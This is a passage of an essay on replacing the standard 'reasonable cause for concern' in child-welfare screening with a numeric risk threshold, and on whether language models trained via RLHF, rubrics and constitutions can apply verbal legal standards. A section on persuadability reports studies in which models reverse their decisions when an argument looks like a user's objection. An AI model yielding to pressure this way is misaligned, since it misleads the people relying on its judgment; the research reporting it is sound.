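Councillors can argue about these rows without agreeing on how bad a missed child is in general. Moving from the second row to the third means 170 more needless visits to find 30 more families, or nearly six needless visits for each extra family found. Councillors are still deciding how many needless visits to accept for each extra family, but they can see the consequences of their choice.

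The council could also ask the public. Suppose that 60 percent of residents say a missed child is 4 times as bad as a needless visit, and 40 percent say 19 times. The median answer, 4, gives a threshold of 0.20, and the mean, 10, gives about 0.09. The 200 families at 0.15 get a visit only if the council uses the mean, so someone still has to choose between the mean and the median after the survey.

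The wording matters too. Earlier studies found that people do not always judge humans and AI systems alike, so residents might accept a different number of needless visits from social workers than from software. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) examine whether people also judge an AI system's behaviour differently once they can see that humans designed it.

Most survey answers will come from people who will never get a visit. If the families likely to score above 0.10 are a small and unpopular minority, the majority can impose any number of needless visits on them without being affected itself. A hearing where those families can object would protect them better than a larger sample. Even a perfectly fair procedure would restore authority only to the public as a whole, and each teacher and nurse would still lose their part in the first draft.

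### Practice in judging

Several European towns have removed road signs, markings and humps. According to Shiffrin, traffic slowed and accidents became less severe, because drivers who cannot rely on signals have to pay attention to the people around them. Shiffrin treats this as only a partial illustration, since driving carefully does little for anyone's character. The main argument is about moral words such as "fair" and "reasonable". Shiffrin compares the ability to apply them to a muscle that weakens without exercise. Waldron (2016), in *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law*, contrasts the reflection that such standards require with "the robotic precision of rules".

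In the city, a social worker who used to judge whether there was cause for concern about a particular child now opens a list of addresses. In ten years, the department may employ nobody who has made that judgement without a score. That would undermine the other remedies, because deferral and appeals both need people who can apply the standard well.

Sheppard, in *Calculating the Standard Error*, reviewed the research on how people respond to legal norms and advised Shiffrin to scale back the claim. A rule can prompt more deliberation than a standard when it conflicts with another norm. A social worker whose list of families to visit includes one that buried a child last week will probably think hard about whether to knock. Shiffrin's own examples include a numeric rule that makes people think. Drivers cannot feel whether their blood alcohol is above 0.08 percent, so they have to ask themselves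 whether they have drunk a reasonable amount and waited long enough.

The city could keep some of the practice by having social workers read the doubtful files and write down their own views before seeing the scores. At twenty minutes a file, the 280 families at 0.15 and 0.40 would take about 93 hours. Comparing the workers' views with the scores would also show where the software or the workers tend to go wrong. Social workers would not consider the 700 families at 0.02, but they didn't have time to consider most of them under the old system either.

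It is less clear that the city should risk families' welfare to give social workers this moral practice, since a family bears the consequences when a social worker judges badly. Shiffrin accepts that standards are a poor choice where people predictably misjudge, and gives the age of sexual consent as an example. Desire distorts people's view of whether a partner is mature enough, and a mistake does grave harm, so the law should draw a clear line. Overwork and prejudice can distort a social worker's view of a family in much the same way.

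### Conduct just inside the line

The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer beyond compensating the victim, should almost never exceed nine times the actual damages. A company that expects a faulty part to do $1 million of harm can work out that it will probably pay no more than $10 million in total. If a recall costs $12 million, it may decide to let the harm happen. If the standard were only that damages must not be "excessive", the company could not make this calculation with any confidence. Shiffrin cites the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy's observation that clear rules help people exploit the system, while people who are unsure exactly what is prohibited tend to be more cautious.

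Justice David Souter argued in 2008 that even a bad man should be able to predict roughly how severe his penalty will be. Shiffrin replies that people need enough warning to avoid doing wrong, but that justice does not entitle them to know in advance what doing wrong will cost them. This is a strong answer for punitive damages, because the company's conduct is wrong whatever the penalty.

It works less well for the city's families. Suppose a father learns that a sixth missed appointment would raise his family's score from 0.09 to 0.11. He has done nothing wrong at either score, and if he responds by taking his child to the clinic, the city should welcome that. If nobody tells parents what affects the score, some may avoid schools and clinics altogether, which is worse for their children than a little gaming.

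Gaming does damage when people change the record without changing what it stands for, as when a school marks an absent child present to spare the parents a visit. Something similar happened in Colombia, which used a poverty score to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover found that around when local officials received the scoring formula, a sudden jump appeared in the number of households just on the eligible side of the line.

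Keeping the threshold secret, as the British police did, would make this harder but would defeat the point of publishing a rationale. A better remedy is to make less depend on which side of the threshold a score falls. Cooper and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Adam Kolber's distinction between smooth laws, in which a small change in the facts makes a small change in the result, and bumpy ones, in which it can make a large change. The city's threshold is bumpy, because lowering a score from 0.101 to 0.099 is enough to prevent a visit.

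Suppose instead that the chance of a visit rises steadily from zero at a score of 0.05 to certainty at 0.15. The same small change in the score now lowers the chance of a visit by only 2 percentage points, so there is little reason to fake a record. But 30 percent of the families at 0.12 would go without a visit by chance, and a parent whose neighbour got the opposite result might find that harder to accept than a fixed threshold. The city could avoid the lottery by sending a letter for low scores, telephoning for higher ones and visiting for the highest.

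It could also keep the old standard in force below the threshold, as Montana does for drivers in fog. A score of 0.09 would then not protect parents whose child arrives at school with bruises. This may be the most effective remedy against gaming, because it restores the uncertainty Kennedy described, but only for people with some reason to worry.

### What the number adds

These arguments can make the old standard sound better than it was. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that it is very hard to find out why people decided as they did, because they may hide their motives or not know them. Investigators can examine an algorithm's objective and training data, and rerun it with one fact changed, if the law requires developers to keep the records. An auditor could change the neighbourhood in a thousand families' records and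 count how many scores crossed 0.10, whereas a social worker put through the same test would notice it.

People who apply standards also trade one value against another, usually without saying so. Suppose one social worker visits families whose estimated risk is 0.15 or higher, and a colleague visits only those at 0.40 or higher. If both estimate the risks correctly, the first is acting as if a missed child were at least 5.7 times as bad as a needless visit, and the second as if it were less bad than that. Both may never have thought about this ratio. Whether a family at 0.15 gets a visit depends on which social worker is assigned the case, and the parents have no way of finding this out.

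Shiffrin replies that unequal results need not be unfair when everybody is honestly trying to find the right answer, as long as the differences are not enormous. That may excuse the social workers, but it does little for a child assigned to the wrong one. It also assumes that the differences are random. If the second social worker is lenient mainly with families who resemble her own, good faith is a weak defence, and discovering the pattern without numbers would take a long investigation.

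A number also lets people know in advance what standard applies. Law & Liberty's *Thinking About the Rule of Law*, a critical review of Waldron's book, argues that law should stay close to rules and leave looser talk of standards to politics, because law loses its authority when people cannot tell the two apart. How to weigh a child's safety against a family's peace is plainly a political question. On this view, councillors should answer it in public, where voters can remove them, rather than leave a social worker to answer it alone on a doorstep.

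But an audit happens only if someone with the power to demand one does so, and the consistency lasts only until the next update. Cooper and colleagues point out that a finished model always gives the same answer to the same facts, but training involves chance, so retraining on slightly different data can change a person's score. A family at 0.11 this year might be at 0.09 next year even if nothing about the family has changed. The city could train several models and treat a family's case as doubtful if the models put it on different sides of the threshold.

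A further objection is that any exact threshold is arbitrary, since no one can show that 0.10 is right and 0.11 is wrong. Many moral limits have this problem. *Vague Value* gives the example of a person who may save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many, although no precise number seems to mark the limit. An arbitrary line can still be fair. The age of adulthood might as well have been nineteen as eighteen, but not twelve or thirty. Within the defensible range, having one line that everybody knows matters more than exactly where it falls. If the city can defend every threshold from 0.05 to 0.20, a family at 0.11 has no good complaint that the council chose 0.10 rather than 0.12, because any other choice would have put some other family just over the line.

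The comparison with the age of majority makes the city's threshold look somewhat fairer than it is. Everyone is below the age line for eighteen years and then crosses it, so over a lifetime it treats people equally. But a poor family with many records may be above 0.10 every year, while a rich family that uses private doctors never comes near it. An arbitrary line is easier to accept when the burden falls on different people at different times, or when crossing it changes little. The city could therefore limit how often it visits a family without new evidence, as well as making its response more gradual.

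### Which losses come from the number itself

Suppose an elected council had chosen the city's numbers after a public hearing where the families most likely to get visits could speak, and had published its reasons. The complaint about authority would mostly disappear, and so would the complaint that nobody could explain the 9. Those losses came from who chose the number and how, so they would have been just as serious if the company had picked an excellent number.

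Suppose the council had also chosen as well as anyone could. It would have used a range of ratios where thoughtful people disagree, a gradual response instead of a single threshold, and records that are hard to fake. It would also have increased the weight it gave to the harm of a visit as soon as visits could lead to deportation. Most of the gaming and much of the distortion of plural values would then disappear too. A different choice of numbers can repair these faults, though a range still needs endpoints and someone can fake any record.

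Some losses would remain. The first family in a situation nobody foresaw would still get whatever result the software produced. Parents with a good reason why the statistics don't fit their case would have to wait for a person to hear it. Social workers would make fewer judgements of their own and so get less practice.

But numbers are not the only cause of these losses. The rule "Visit any family that a teacher reports" has no threshold or weight in it, and it would also go wrong in unforeseen cases, ignore the parents' explanation and leave the social worker little to think about. Any firm rule causes these problems because it settles the answer before the case arises. A number also sets an exact exchange rate between a missed child and a needless visit. A rule in words can leave that rate unstated, which makes it much harder for critics to find.

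## Can an AI system apply the standard in words instead?

The city could keep the phrase "reasonable cause for concern" instead of replacing it with a number. A language model can read a family's file, a teacher's note and a letter from the parents, and write a reasoned opinion on whether there is such cause. If the parents explain that they work nights and took their child to another doctor, the opinion can take that into account, even though no field in the database records it.

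Companies that build language models already guide them partly with standards written in words. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares the model to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to use judgement instead of "following rigid checklists". It gives the reasons behind its principles so that the model can work out what to do in situations the rules don't anticipate. An earlier version was mostly a list of separate principles, but Anthropic now thinks models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules" (quoted in The Decoder). The constitution still sets a few fixed limits, which Anthropic calls hard constraints, including a ban on helping with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

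OpenAI puts more weight on ranking instructions, and its *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between those from the company, developers who build on its models, and users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher one. Hard safety boundaries override a user's request for help making a bomb. The ranking determines which instruction takes priority, but the model has to judge how suspicious a question about fertiliser must be before it counts as such a request.

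Both companies therefore combine fixed outer limits with standards inside them, much as British safety law does. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of Anthropic's document offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. But the document also defines terms, works through examples and ranks priorities, which gives outsiders a basis for holding the company to account.

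Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that researchers should make the law's reasonable person an explicit goal for AI models. Few disputes reach court, which Rane takes as a sign that people mostly agree on what is reasonable. This is weak evidence, since people also avoid court because it is expensive. Rane argues more convincingly that the kind of mistake a model makes matters as well as the number, because people can understand and work around a reasonable mistake. Rane also warns that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may sometimes text while driving. A model that only imitates what people do would learn their bad habits too, so someone has to mark some conduct as better than other conduct during training.

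### How the words turn back into scores

A written principle changes a model only if developers train the model on it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. In the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a human annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer recommends seeing a doctor and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour, while another recommends relaxing and getting some sleep. An annotator might care about accuracy, referring people to experts or not frightening them, all of which are good principles. The annotator decides which principle takes priority in this case by clicking on an answer, but doesn't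 record why.

The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to turn such choices into scores. The usual assumption is that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If three in four annotators prefer the answer that recommends a doctor, it has to score ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the other. If nine in ten prefer it, the difference is about 2.2. This turns judgments of "better" or "worse" into a cardinal scale. A three-to-one split gives the same difference of 1.1 whether all the annotators found the choice hard or a quarter of them firmly believed that chatbots should stop frightening people.

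Finally, the developers train the language model to earn high scores while staying close to its earlier version. A weight, λ, sets how strongly training penalises departures from that version. If the two answers were equally likely at first and training finds the exact optimum, the odds in favour of the doctor are 3 to the power of 1/λ. With λ at 1, they are 3 to 1, the same as the annotators' split. With λ at 0.5, they are 9 to 1. With λ at 0.1, they are 59,049 to 1, so users will almost never see the answer that a quarter of the annotators preferred.

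Using written principles changes this process, but the scores remain. In the method Anthropic introduced for its first constitution, a model replaces the annotator and picks the answer that better fits a principle. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as explaining that the model drew one principle from the list each time. If a list has eight principles about harm and two about helpfulness, and each is equally likely to be drawn, harm gets four times as many comparisons. The number of principles on a topic then acts as a loss weight. According to Azar, Anthropic also uses the new constitution to rank answers.

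OpenAI made the arithmetic explicit in 2024 with a method called rule-based rewards. Its researchers broke a refusal policy into true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user." A grading model estimated how likely each statement was to be true. The researchers fitted weights for these estimates using examples of better and worse replies, then added the weighted sum to an ordinary helpfulness score.

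Scoring guides, or rubrics, have since become longer and more specific. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used such rubrics for training. They tried both adding up weighted criteria and having a grading model read the whole rubric and give one overall score. The second approach needs no written weights, but the grader must still weigh the criteria against each other to reach its score.

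Suppose a guide for the tired user's question gives 5 points for accuracy, 4 for referring the user to a doctor and 3 for avoiding needless alarm:

| Answer | Score | Score if avoiding alarm is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, refers to a doctor, alarming | 9 | 9 |
| Accurate, no referral, calm | 8 | 10 |
| Inaccurate, refers to a doctor, calm | 7 | 9 |

Training favours the first answer under one set of points and the second under the other, although the wording of the three principles is the same.

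Such choices can be hard to spot. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's judgment in a criminal case is from the court's by adding two weighted differences, one for the type of outcome and one for the length of the sentence. It compares sentences on a logarithmic scale. If the unit is months, imposing two years instead of one counts as about the same error as imposing twenty instead of ten, though a prisoner would probably consider the extra ten years much worse than the extra one.

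### How much the graders decide

Buyl and colleagues call annotators' freedom to decide what is better "alignment discretion", by analogy with judicial discretion, and they tried to measure it. They used two public datasets of human choices between pairs of chatbot answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, and 21 principles that another project collected. They asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair better fitted each principle, or whether neither did.

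The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 percent of pairs of answers. In the rest, they either favoured only one answer or favoured neither. When they favoured only one, annotators still chose the other 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent of the time in Peking's.

Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling those choices arbitrary. Neither the company nor the university had given its annotators these 21 principles, so an annotator who went against them may have had a good reason that the list left out. GPT-4o may also have misread a principle. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the agreed answer less than 1 percent of the time, but its answers were mostly being compared with its own judgments. The results do show that a list of principles leaves a lot undecided, and that the annotators' clicks alone can't show whether an annotator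 had a good reason or was careless.

The researchers also worked out how each annotator ranked the principles by looking at which one the annotator favored when two conflicted. They then counted how many pairs of principles a model ranked in the opposite order from the human annotators. A random ranking would reverse about 50 percent of pairs. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data reversed 14 to 21 percent. Two small language models reversed 39 and 69 percent before the researchers trained them with those reward models, and 44 and 71 percent afterward, so the training did not bring either model closer to the humans.

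The researchers used small models and tested which of two answers the models preferred, not what they wrote. Large companies may get better results. But the experiment shows that a standard can change at several points between the written principle and the finished model. A judge's reading of a statute passes through fewer intermediaries, and the judge publishes reasons that a higher court can reject. Buyl and colleagues want developers to record the reasons for annotators' choices and to publish measurements of discretion alongside their models.

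### Do models find the same things reasonable as people do?

A model might interpret "reasonable" much as people do, even if nobody can trace how it learned to. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested this by repeating three published experiments with models in place of people, collecting about 10,000 answers. Each answer came from a fresh session with no memory of the others, so a model's answer to one version of a case could not affect its answer to the other.

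The models reproduced some patterns in human judgment that conflict with the textbooks. In negligence cases, they gave more weight to what other people do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost, as Jaeger's participants did. Like ordinary consumers, they also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair. The negligence result is impressive because a model can state the Hand formula on request and could simply have applied it.

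But Arbel found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. They exaggerated some effects and shrank others. This is a serious limitation for a developer who hoped to avoid choosing weights by using a model.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 Americans 25 questions about amounts, 13 of which came from Tobia's study. About half the respondents gave the reasonable amount and half gave the ideal one. The researchers also asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amounts, twenty times each, and told them to give a number without any reasoning.

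The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones. They were also much more uniform. Asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, the models almost always answered 24. At least half of their answers put the fee for a demonstration in a park at exactly $50, while people's answers were typically $75 away from the human median. On some questions, the typical answers differed too:

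| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

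Patel and colleagues see signs that the models favour governments and companies, though they did not design their questions to test for that. They also write that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with 90 days' detention against 10.

Memorized legal rules may explain some of these results. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and 24 hours is a common notice period in state rental laws. A model trained on many texts containing those figures may have repeated them instead of applying the standard. Detention was also one of the few questions on which the models varied more than people did, perhaps because only some models reproduced the 90-day figure.

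The ban on reasoning makes this more likely, because the model has to give a number immediately. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025. A current model allowed to reason might account for who the immigrant is and why removal is taking so long. The experiment is better evidence of how models answer short questions quickly, which is how many people use chatbots, than of how they would handle a full case file.

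The models' answers were also closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of everyone else. These differences were consistent across groups of models but small. For example, on a similarity measure where 1 means an identical pattern, the models averaged 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women.

### When the law points one way and sympathy the other

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a full case to decide, an appeal in an invented war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant, whereas GPT-4o, like law students in the earlier experiment, responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make it decide more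 like a judge, but none worked.

They then used a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law applied. Some judges had to use a fixed rule, which picks the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to use an open standard, which picks the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Critics quoted by Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, expected judges to bend the standard in favour of injured plaintiffs. Klerman and Spamann found only weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions.

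In the paper *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5, which followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges had followed it 52 percent of the time, about as often as if they had chosen between the two states at random. They followed it slightly more often under the rule, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers could count correct answers only because lawyers agree on how this standard applies to these facts. The result therefore shows only that GPT-5 can apply a standard that earlier decisions have made definite. It leaves open what the model does when a judge would have to weigh a child's safety against a family's peace without a precedent to follow.

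In a passage from *Judge AI* that the bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quotes, Posner and Saran argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. This power is Hart's "unless", and the driver with the bleeding passenger depends on it. But the experiments are poor evidence that judges use it well, because neither separated exceptions made for good reasons from those made for bad ones. The legal result can be just even when the defendant is likeable, and some judges in the accident case got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*.

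*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested the conflict between law and justice more directly, comparing three models with ordinary people and legal professionals in six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two under either instruction. Asking the models for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference, though asking them to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid. Changing one word in the instructions therefore moved the models from one extreme to the other, much as a weighted sum jumps between extreme policies when its weights pass a certain point.

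Newer models may balance better. Tu and colleagues collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment, a judgment that applied the statute rigidly and a judgment that relied on grounds the law didn't support. The researchers tested models on half of the cases and recorded which of the three judgments each model's outcome came closest to:

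| Model | Court's judgment | Rigid judgment | Unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models nearly always came closest to the court's decision. When they missed, they were more likely to be too rigid, which fits the earlier findings, but GPT-5.6 missed only eight times. The three models with downloadable weights usually erred in the other direction. Recordings or footage of all the cases were already public, so a model may have recognised some of them despite the changed names. Agreeing with a court also does not make a model right, but these results make it hard to argue that language models can only apply rules.

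### Open to argument, or easy to persuade?

Unlike a threshold of 0.10, a model can take into account what the parents who work nights say in their letter, but the result may then depend on how well they write. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a good judge has to be open to argument without always agreeing with the better advocate.

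The experiment used fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so that either side could reasonably win. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, then read one argument for each party. Three of the advocates also served as judges. Because each advocate argued both sides, it should have won half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference.

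All twenty judges favoured the stronger advocates. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in between 63 and more than 90 percent of cases, depending on the judge. This is not necessarily a fault, since a hearing is meant to let good arguments win. When Suttle and Lillis showed an advocate the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case, it beat the same advocate without them in all eight comparisons, so the judges were responding partly to legal content. But the effect was small, and better content of this kind did not account for most of the stronger advocates' advantage.

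The order of the arguments also affected the outcome, though it has no legal relevance. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments in the cases where the strongest advocate had faced the weakest. This changed the winner in 11 percent of trials for the most consistent judge, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58 percent for the least consistent, a small GPT model set to do almost no reasoning. The small model had seemed the hardest to persuade in the main experiment, but it probably couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one and so chose almost at random.

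Some models also changed their decisions when challenged. In another test, the judges first decided a case from the facts alone and then read an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large reasoning budget, changed its decision in 11 percent of cases when it saw only the facts and the new argument, and in 55 percent when it also saw its own earlier decision, which made the argument look like a user's objection. GPT-5.1's rate fell slightly, from 17 to 11 percent. A parent who argues with the city's chatbot might therefore do much better than one who makes the same points in a first letter.

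The city could run each doubtful file twice, once with the parents' letter first and once with the teacher's note first, and send the file to a social worker if the results differed. At the steadiest judge's rate, about 31 of the 280 families scored at 0.15 and 0.40 would be sent on. The true number would probably be lower, because Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases that divide experts. Swapping the order would not help a family whose letter is badly written, because the family would lose either way. The city could have a model draft the best case for every family from the same facts, which is more help than most families get now.

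### One answer for everyone

If a chatbot tells every landlord and tenant who asks about notice that the answer is 24 hours, it may have made a rule instead of applying a standard. Patel and colleagues think that the models treated a standard like a rule. The definition by timing seems too strict if it implies that a trained model always does this because developers fix its parameters before any case arises, since a judge's character and education are also mostly fixed before the trial. A standard differs from a rule in that the facts of a case can change the answer in ways nobody listed beforehand.

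The landlord question included no facts about a particular case, so it can't show whether the model is applying a standard or a fixed rule. A careful person might also say 24 hours each time, as a starting point. A better test would add a burst pipe, a tenant who sleeps during the day after night shifts, or a landlord who has already come in four times this month. If the model still answered 24 hours, it would be enforcing a rule that no legislature had passed. If its answer changed to "immediately" for the pipe and two days for the night worker, it would be applying a standard. That would be true even if it gave every similar tenant the same answer, because applying a standard well includes treating like cases alike.

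Even a model that passes this test differs from a large number of people applying the same phrase. Suppose social workers each misjudge one family in ten, for their own separate reasons. About 1,000 of every 10,000 families suffer a mistake, but a misjudged family that moves or asks for a second opinion will probably get a better answer. A single model with the same error rate may misjudge the same kind of family every time, such as those whose parents work nights, and a second opinion from that model will repeat the mistake. An auditor can more easily find and correct a consistent error, but until someone does, the same families bear all of the mistakes.

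Disagreement among people is also how a standard develops. Suttle and Lillis could find hard cases because some judges had dissented and published their reasons, which later courts may adopt. If one model had decided all fifteen appeals, there would have been no dissents to find. Posner would rather have a person than a language model toss the coin in the closest cases, "so we can argue about it", according to the University of Chicago Law School.

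A model that applies the standard in words still implies an exchange rate between missed children and needless visits. To estimate it, the city could give the model 1,000 old files that already have good risk estimates and see at what level of risk it begins to recommend visits. If it recommends them for most families above 0.25 and few below, it is acting as if a missed child were about three times as bad as a needless visit. Nobody wrote that ratio down, and it may have come from annotators in another country who were judging answers about something else. As with OpenAI's moderation tool, the city would have to check again after every update.

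Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, suggested in 2024 that language models might help courts find the ordinary meaning of words, after asking one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Models do fairly well at such questions. For instance, their estimates of what people would call a vehicle correlate with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) accept for the sake of argument that the match could become very close. They argue that deciding whether a legal term applies is still a value judgement, and that predicting what most people would say gives nobody the authority to make that judgement.

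Arbel suggests a more modest use, in which the judge still decides but consults the model as a dictionary of what ordinary people consider reasonable. A judge who departs from the common view would then have to justify it openly. This answers much of the objection, provided that the dictionary is accurate and people remain free to disagree with it. If the screen shows "90 days" but the public's answer was 10, the official reading it would need to know that.
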